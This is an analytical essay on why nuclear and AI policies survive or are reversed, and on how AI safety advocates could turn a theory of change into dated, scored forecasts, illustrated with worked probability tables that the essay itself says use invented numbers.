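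The evidence from Switzerland and Italy is less clear. Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, but the law set no closing dates for existing ones, so most of the industry remained to argue for a reversal. Italy had no reactors left, yet its government proposed a return to nuclear power in 2025, as it had before Fukushima. The lack of a nuclear industry may make a revival harder, but it doesn't prevent politicians from proposing one.

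The claim that older policies are harder to reverse **mispredicted** the cases of Sweden and Belgium, which abandoned their promises to close reactors after 29 and 22 years. None of the closed reactors in these five countries has reopened, so promises were easier to reverse than closures. This fits the idea that policies last when reversing them is expensive, but it counts as **explained afterwards** because the distinction between promises and closures comes from looking at the outcomes.

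### Who forecast the reversals

Soon after Sweden's 2009 announcement, Bergenäs predicted that a nuclear phase-out policy, "other than a hollow declaration", was unlikely to return. The governing parties had agreed on one policy, while the left was divided. The left had governed for most of 1980 to 2006 without producing a workable plan. Replacing the reactors would have been expensive, and 62% of Swedes supported nuclear power.

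The forecast still held after Fukushima led Germany, Belgium and Italy to return to their earlier phase-outs. Swedish parties agreed in 2016 on a goal of fully renewable electricity by 2040, but they set no date for closing reactors. The verdict is **predicted**, although the exception for hollow declarations made the forecast easier to meet. Bergenäs was less accurate about the reactors themselves, because he thought Swedish nuclear power would last and four of the ten working reactors closed within eleven years.

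He relied on the cost of replacement electricity, party positions and public opinion, not on feedback theory. Bratt had similar grounds for forecasting that Japan would return to nuclear power if alternatives proved too expensive. The cost condition in Belgium's 2011 agreement was a good reason to doubt the closing date, but it wasn't a forecast of repeal.

### AI rules that governments revoked, replaced or delayed

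An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to reverse, because a new president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Companies began reporting in early 2024, but the department never finished a detailed rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

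Some related federal rules survived. An order Trump signed in December 2020 required agencies to keep inventories of the AI systems they use. A 2024 memorandum under Biden added that people should receive notice when an agency uses AI, be able to opt out, and have access to human review and appeal. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump's replacement memorandum of April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal but dropped notice and opting out. The 2024 memorandum had introduced all of these protections for the public, so their starting date can't explain why only some survived.

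Colorado's law would have required companies to take care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Industry criticized it strongly, and its starting date moved from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement 17 days later.

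The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026, compares the two laws). Companies must instead tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and allow corrections and human review. The new law is stricter in at least one respect, because it ends exemptions for some federally regulated companies (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law*, 2026). Both parties supported the replacement. One of its sponsors, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" when speaking about the original law (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

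In two years, the first law had given job applicants and tenants nothing they might have defended, while companies could estimate what it would cost them. Feedback theory would predict its repeal. But the governor had signed the law reluctantly, so it was also weak from the start, and one case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The EU amended its AI Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due to begin. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

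The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) officially justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The regulation also softened an existing duty, so companies that had to ensure their staff understood AI now only have to take measures to support this. But it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

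### Did it matter whether a rule had started?

| Rule | Already operating when the government reconsidered it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US: developers report safety tests | Yes, partly | Revoked |
| US: agencies list their AI systems | Yes | Kept |
| US: human oversight and appeal | Yes | Kept |
| US: notice and opting out | Yes | Dropped |
| EU: banned uses of AI | Yes | Kept and extended |
| EU: staff must understand AI | Yes | Weakened |
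| EU: duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Kept |
| EU: transparency | No | Began on schedule |
| EU: high-risk systems | No | Delayed |
| Colorado: preventing discrimination | No | Replaced |

Four of the seven rules already in operation survived without being weakened, compared with one of the three that had not begun. If being in operation made no difference to which five of the ten survived, a result at least this favourable to the operating rules would still occur half the time. The ten rules also come from only three governments, so they aren't ten independent tests. Rules may be safer once they have started, but these cases provide almost no support for that claim.

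Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret, because legislators often give the most expensive and disputed duties the latest starting dates. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were among the most demanding in the AI Act, so they might have been delayed even if they had been due to start a year earlier.

The evidence about enforcing bodies is a little better. The AI Office was already working and gained responsibilities, while duties that depended on unprepared national authorities were delayed. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, survived the revocation of Biden's order, under a new name and with a different emphasis. Colorado's attorney general had authority to enforce the 2024 law but had adopted no rules under it, and agreed during the federal lawsuit to hold off on enforcing it. The lack of rules and enforcement may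 have resulted from the law's weakness rather than caused it, since legislators were already trying to rewrite the law.

An advocacy group could use existing laws to test whether starting dates and constituencies affect how long a rule lasts. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. Auditors will earn nothing from them before then, and developers have time to lobby for changes. If the theory is right, Illinois is more likely to weaken or delay its audits before January 2028 than California is to weaken SB 53. The group might put the chances at 30% for Illinois and 10% for California, and should agree beforehand not to count the test if Congress overrides both laws.

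## How to build an AI safety theory of change from tested predictions

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce an outcome. The odds that a group might write down for the Illinois and California laws are one part of that chain. Few groups write out the whole chain, but Stachowiak (2013) points out in *Pathways for Change* that advocates and their funders have one anyway, because their beliefs about how change happens determine which tactics they choose.

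### The theories advocates already use

Stachowiak's guide for American advocacy groups summarises ten theories. Five are meant to explain policy change in general: punctuated equilibrium, policy windows, advocacy coalitions, rule by a small elite, and rule by officials together with a stable circle of business and civic leaders. The other five are about tactics, such as framing a message, winning media coverage and organising a community.

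According to the guide, punctuated equilibrium suits a group that wants a large change and has strong media skills, while coalition theory suits one with close allies and a sympathetic administration in office. These traits suggest that the group could carry out a strategy, but they aren't evidence that the strategy works. If a group chose its theory this way, being good at press work would lead it to believe that press work changes policy.

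Stachowiak also suggests that groups may do better working within one general theory than several. A shared theory helps staff agree on tactics, but Tetlock found that experts with one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on several, and no single theory covers all of attention, passage and survival. Summaries can also loosen a theory's conditions. In the guide's version of Kingdon, two of the three streams are enough to get an issue onto the agenda, whereas Herweg and colleagues require all three to be ready. The guide's diagrams use solid lines for outcomes stated in the original research and dotted lines for hypothetical ones, a habit worth copying.

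Perry and Uuk (2019) brought this literature to AI safety in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, which proposed a new subfield to study how governments make policy. Most researchers at the time were instead asking which policies governments should adopt. The essay follows the stages model, using multiple streams and focusing events to explain how issues reach the agenda, and advocacy coalitions to explain how governments adopt policies. Perry and Uuk acknowledge that they left out punctuated equilibrium, diffusion and institutional theories, which researchers have tested on the most data.

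Perry and Uuk underestimated how public the fight over AI safety standards would become. They expected it to stay largely among regulators, experts and business, because regulation seldom interests the public and they saw little incentive for people to organise around risks that seemed remote and abstract. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI-focused super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) spent $72.3 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question combined the two, so some of these voters may have cared only about a data centre near their home.

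Most current advice to AI safety groups assumes Kingdon's account. The blogger gabsherm cites Kingdon in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* and says that the organisations with the most influence after a crisis are those that had already refined their proposals and knew people who could get them heard. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests drafting rules that have no chance today, in case an incident changes the politics.

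Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, also starts from the policy window that ChatGPT opened in late 2022, but argues that safety groups used it badly by pushing for binding rules on dangers that did not exist yet. Such rules have immediate costs and distant benefits, and they gave opponents a reason to organise. Leicht thinks building up institutions such as the AI safety institutes would have been wiser. This argument is close to policy feedback theory, though Leicht doesn't use the term. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build their own capacity.

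Other advocates assume different theories. themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, expects AI companies to resist any rule that would seriously reduce their profits, as Stigler would, but also expects the struggle to last decades, which is closer to Sabatier's theory. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have an opening, if not a moral duty, to act unless Congress does. That assumes advocates blocked in one venue can move to a friendlier one, as Baumgartner and Jones describe.

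### Turning a plan into dated forecasts

A group can't plan around a policy "window" until somebody specifies which policy could pass, in which legislature, and by when. In September 2026, two articles published a week apart described the window differently. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on behalf of OpenAI that the company wanted mandatory national safety rules and would support state bills until Congress passed them. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the window for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". They could both be right, because Lehane was writing about any American legislature at any time, while Everett and Gold were writing about Congress before November.

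So the group should build the chain backward from an exact outcome. For the AI testing bill, this might be a federal statute, signed by 31 December 2028, that requires developers of the most powerful models to submit them to outside testing before release. A state law or other near miss would not count, though the group could forecast it separately.

The group should next look up a base rate, before it considers its own plans. The 98 lobbying issues suggest that a proposal has about a 24% chance of success if the White House does not oppose it and 6% if it does, so the president's position matters a great deal.

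Democrats won November's midterms by a wide margin. The next day, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. But any AI law will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Even with those numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override a veto.

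The group then divides the route to the outcome into links and picks, for each one, the theory that tries to answer that question:

| Link | Theory that deals with it | Source of a first estimate | Evidence that the link has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress gives testing serious attention | Multiple streams, focusing events | How many comparable issues got a committee vote in a new majority's first year | No committee vote on a testing bill by the end of 2027 |
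| A workable draft is ready | Multiple streams | The group's own record of meeting deadlines | No finished text, cost estimate and sponsor by June 2027 |
| The bill passes | Interest-group and institutional theories | The 98 lobbying issues, and a list of who can block the bill | The Congress ends while someone on the list still blocks it |
| The law survives | Policy feedback | What happened to earlier laws in the field | Congress delays or weakens the testing duty within two years |

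Each probability should assume that the earlier links have held. For example, a bill's chance of passing if Congress is paying attention and the draft is ready can be much higher than an average bill's.

Hashim's post contains a forecast that comes close to this standard. He suspects that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. The content is clear enough to check, but the forecast lacks a closing date and a probability, and "pass" could mean a vote in Congress or the president's signature. If he had written "60% that both chambers approve it by 30 April 2027", readers could score the forecast.

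The last steps are clerical and probably the easiest to skip. The group dates the forecasts, names a person outside the campaign to judge them, and stores them where nobody can edit them. It gives each link's forecast a Brier score when that link's deadline passes. The group would learn very little from scoring only the final outcome, because a plan with a 5% chance will nearly always fail even if every estimate in it was right.

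### A chain with invented numbers

Suppose the group estimates a 60% chance that a window opens within two years and a 50% chance that its draft will be ready. If both happen, it estimates a 30% chance that the bill passes and, if it does, a 60% chance that the law survives its first two years. Multiplying these gives a 5.4% chance of success. Raising the chance that the draft is ready to 90% would nearly double the chance of success, to 9.7%.

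Suppose the group can afford only one of three projects. Drafting raises readiness from 50% to 90%, coalition work adds 15 percentage points to the chance of passage, and preparing to defend the law raises survival from 60% to 80%. Drafting looks like the best use of money, but that conclusion depends on the starting 30% chance of passage.

| Project | Result if the chance of passage is 30% | Result if it is really 10% |
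|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Finish the draft | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Build the coalition | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Prepare to defend the law | 7.2% | 2.4% |

A ready draft is worth little if Congress would reject it, but the coalition adds 2.7 points in both columns. The two projects are equally good when the chance of passage is about 19%. The group therefore needs only some confidence about whether the chance is above or below 19%, not a precise estimate.

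The chain also allows only one route to a law, which is too few. The ADVANCE Act passed quietly inside another bill, so a chain that begins with a window would have given it no chance at all. Somebody else's draft might pass too. The next table adds both possibilities, again with invented numbers:

| Has a window opened? | Is the group's draft ready? | Chance of this combination | Chance that a testing law passes | Chance that it passes and survives |
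|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 15% | 2.7% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 10% | 1.2% |
| No | No | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 9.3%. Leaving out the third row lowers it by only 1.2 points, but the group would then see no reason to spend a quiet year looking for a larger bill to attach its text to. The second row matters more for deciding where to spend money. Raising readiness to 90% brings the total to 12.4%, a gain of 3.1 points. The gain is smaller than the 4.3 points predicted by the simple chain because some of the laws that the group would have credited to its draft would have passed without it.

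The group also needs a rule for revising its estimates, so that it neither ignores a defeat nor overreacts to it. A simple rule is to treat the 30% as if it came from ten earlier cases, three of which passed, and to add new cases as they happen. One failure lowers the estimate to 3 in 11, or 27%. Six in a row lower it to 3 in 16, or 19%, the point at which coalition work overtakes drafting. No group will see six federal windows in two years, so it should also count similar bills that other people promote, including those it dislikes.

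### Four strategies compared

Advocates mostly choose among four strategies, and the cases in earlier sections include a success and a failure for each.

| Strategy | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare drafts for a window | Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for years, and passed one 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* accident | The 1977 bills on recombinant DNA had a text, powerful sponsors and a new president, and all of them failed |
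| Build a coalition over years | Canada adopted major gun controls only after a gun control coalition had formed | Pressure from Sweden's anti-nuclear coalition did not explain the government's decisions after Chernobyl |
| Start in the states | New York and Illinois reused California's text within a year | A copied law adds few duties for developers who already obey the original, and Congress may override all three |
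| Negotiate with the companies | OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which has the strictest audit rule of any state | AI companies urged New York to follow California's text, and the state's law became weaker |

This is an unusually good time to draft AI legislation. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht predicts that both parties will enter 2027 feeling they can't face another election having done nothing about AI. But draft bills are less scarce than they were. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals. Since then Congress has received the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's text and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that members of both parties floated more after the summer's break-ins. One more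 general draft would probably change little. Leicht's narrower recommendation is to build safety measures into bills on subjects voters already care about. A child-safety bill could require tests for deceptive and sycophantic behaviour in place of age checks, and the same tests would be useful for more powerful models.

Waiting for an accident is a weaker version of this strategy. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, objects that AI could go well until it goes very badly, so the first serious accident might also be catastrophic. ChatGPT's release opened a policy window without an accident, but the results were modest. *The Option Space* lists changes to the EU AI Act and new safety institutes, but no binding international agreement.

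**Coalitions.** People who want to build a coalition can now cite election results, but those results are weaker evidence than they look. Gage reports that safety and populist super PACs outspent their opponents by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, and that all eleven candidates whom two populist groups targeted lost. When one party does extremely well, a group can get a perfect record by opposing candidates who were going to lose anyway. A fair test would compare those eleven with similar candidates whom nobody targeted.

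The coalition may also be narrower than its spending suggests. Gage counts six factions in AI politics, and *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI, and others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. In Sabatier's terms, this looks like a disagreement about policy core beliefs, which would make them two coalitions that sometimes vote together. They could probably agree on a testing bill, but it would be risky to assume they will still agree in five years.

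**States.** Leicht warned in 2025 that state laws would be "poisoned wins", because opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause. The evidence since then is mixed. President Trump's order against state AI laws and the collapse of Colorado's first law fit the warning. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and the main federal bill now includes independent audits. It's unclear whether the state laws helped or hurt that bill. A group that starts in a state should therefore treat the state law as an outcome in its own right, and claim a federal benefit only if it can explain how the state law would lead to it.

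Negotiating with AI companies is attractive because they have something to gain. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* suggests that large firms may accept federal rules in return for uniformity and protection from liability. The danger is that the group settles for a weaker outcome than it wanted. Suppose a bill with mandatory testing has a 30% chance of passing. Company support raises the chance of passage to 50%, but the final text keeps mandatory testing only half the time, so the chance of a law with testing falls to 25%. The group will notice this only if it defined its outcome before the talks began. Company promises also tend to be short-lived, as OpenAI's change of mind on licensing between 2023 and 2025 showed, so a forecast that relies on one should expire early.

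### Are past technologies a fair guide to AI?

Most of the estimates above come from older disputes over reactors, crops, encryption and other technologies, and AI may be too different for them to apply. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The differences they repeatedly mention are that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it advances faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead its development, and that nothing has produced the kind of agreement about its dangers that followed Hiroshima.

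Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology is still useful because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry between states, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These uses do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely, but borrowing a base rate does. If 5 of 35 countries gave up nuclear power after Fukushima, that is a reason to expect a similar share to restrict AI after an accident only if the two situations are alike in whatever made governments act or refuse to act.

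These differences affect different steps in the theory of change. The speed of AI progress mostly affects drafting and survival. By the time a policy window opens, a text that a group finishes in 2027 may be as incomplete as the EU's 2021 draft was when ChatGPT appeared. Fast progress may also cause alarming events more often, and so open more windows. Hatz adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

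AI has a small number of private developers, much as a few seed companies dominated modified crops, whereas governments created and controlled the early nuclear industry. Stigler's theory implies that so few firms will organise easily, but AI developers have split over pre-emption, and regulators have fewer companies to inspect. The number may not stay small, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can run it. Uranium has no equivalent to published weights. An inspection regime for a handful of firms would not cover the people running published models.

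International rivalry gives opponents of a testing law a strong argument, that it would help China. The nuclear record is discouraging. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the United States formally offered such a plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a policy window as big as any in the century closed without an agreement. But a domestic testing law doesn't need a rival's consent, as a treaty does, and the United States licensed civilian reactors throughout the Cold War.

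Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, as they did about recombinant DNA. Bills to regulate that research died after specialists had become less worried. If AI researchers became more worried, the same process could help a testing bill, so the recombinant DNA case is better evidence that expert opinion matters than of which way it will move. According to Leicht, politicians in Washington treated AI experts as neutral guides in 2023, but by 2025 they could look up which side each expert had taken on SB 1047.

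Each of these features has appeared in some earlier technology, though perhaps never all together. That is a reason to trust the old estimates less, but not to replace them with hopeful ones. A group that doubts the comparison could apply the revision rule above with the ten earlier cases at half weight, as 1.5 successes in 5. The starting estimate is still 30%, but after four failed AI bills it falls to 17%, compared with 21% at full weight. Someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it should therefore change their mind faster as AI cases accumulate. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz covers, call the difficulty of learning from a single history the "n=1 problem". Counting state AI bills and AI laws abroad as separate cases only partly solves it, because many of them copy one another.

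### Where these plans usually go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to choose a theory because it supports the group's existing plan. A research institute finds Kingdon convincing because he advises having a proposal ready. A campaigning group prefers Baumgartner and Jones, and a lobbying firm prefers to think that access to a few officials decides everything. To guard against this, a group can have someone who dislikes the plan pick the theory for each link in the chain and supply a rival set of numbers. It can also write the chain for a strategy it doesn't want to follow and see whether that strategy scores higher.

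Small errors also compound. If every estimate in the worked chain is 10 points too high, the real chance of success is 2.0%, not 5.4%. People who work on a bill every day are likely to err in the same direction on each link, so the errors won't cancel out.

A campaign can easily mistake activity for progress, reporting meetings and press mentions to its funders when it may not have advanced any link in its causal chain. Groups just as commonly refuse to accept that a link has failed, saying that the policy window is still open or that an executive order was what they really wanted. The table therefore needs to state, before the work starts, what evidence would show that each link has failed.

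Many plans leave out the possibility that a campaign will do harm. In 2024 Leicht described how some advocates had stressed the danger of AI-designed pathogens, then lost credibility when evidence suggested that the risk from the models of the time was limited. SB 1047 left behind an organised opposition. A weak early law can also limit how strict a later one can be, as in Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model. If a failed campaign in 2027 would cut the chance of passage in 2029 from 30% to 20%, the group should subtract that loss from the value of trying now, and on some estimates it should wait.
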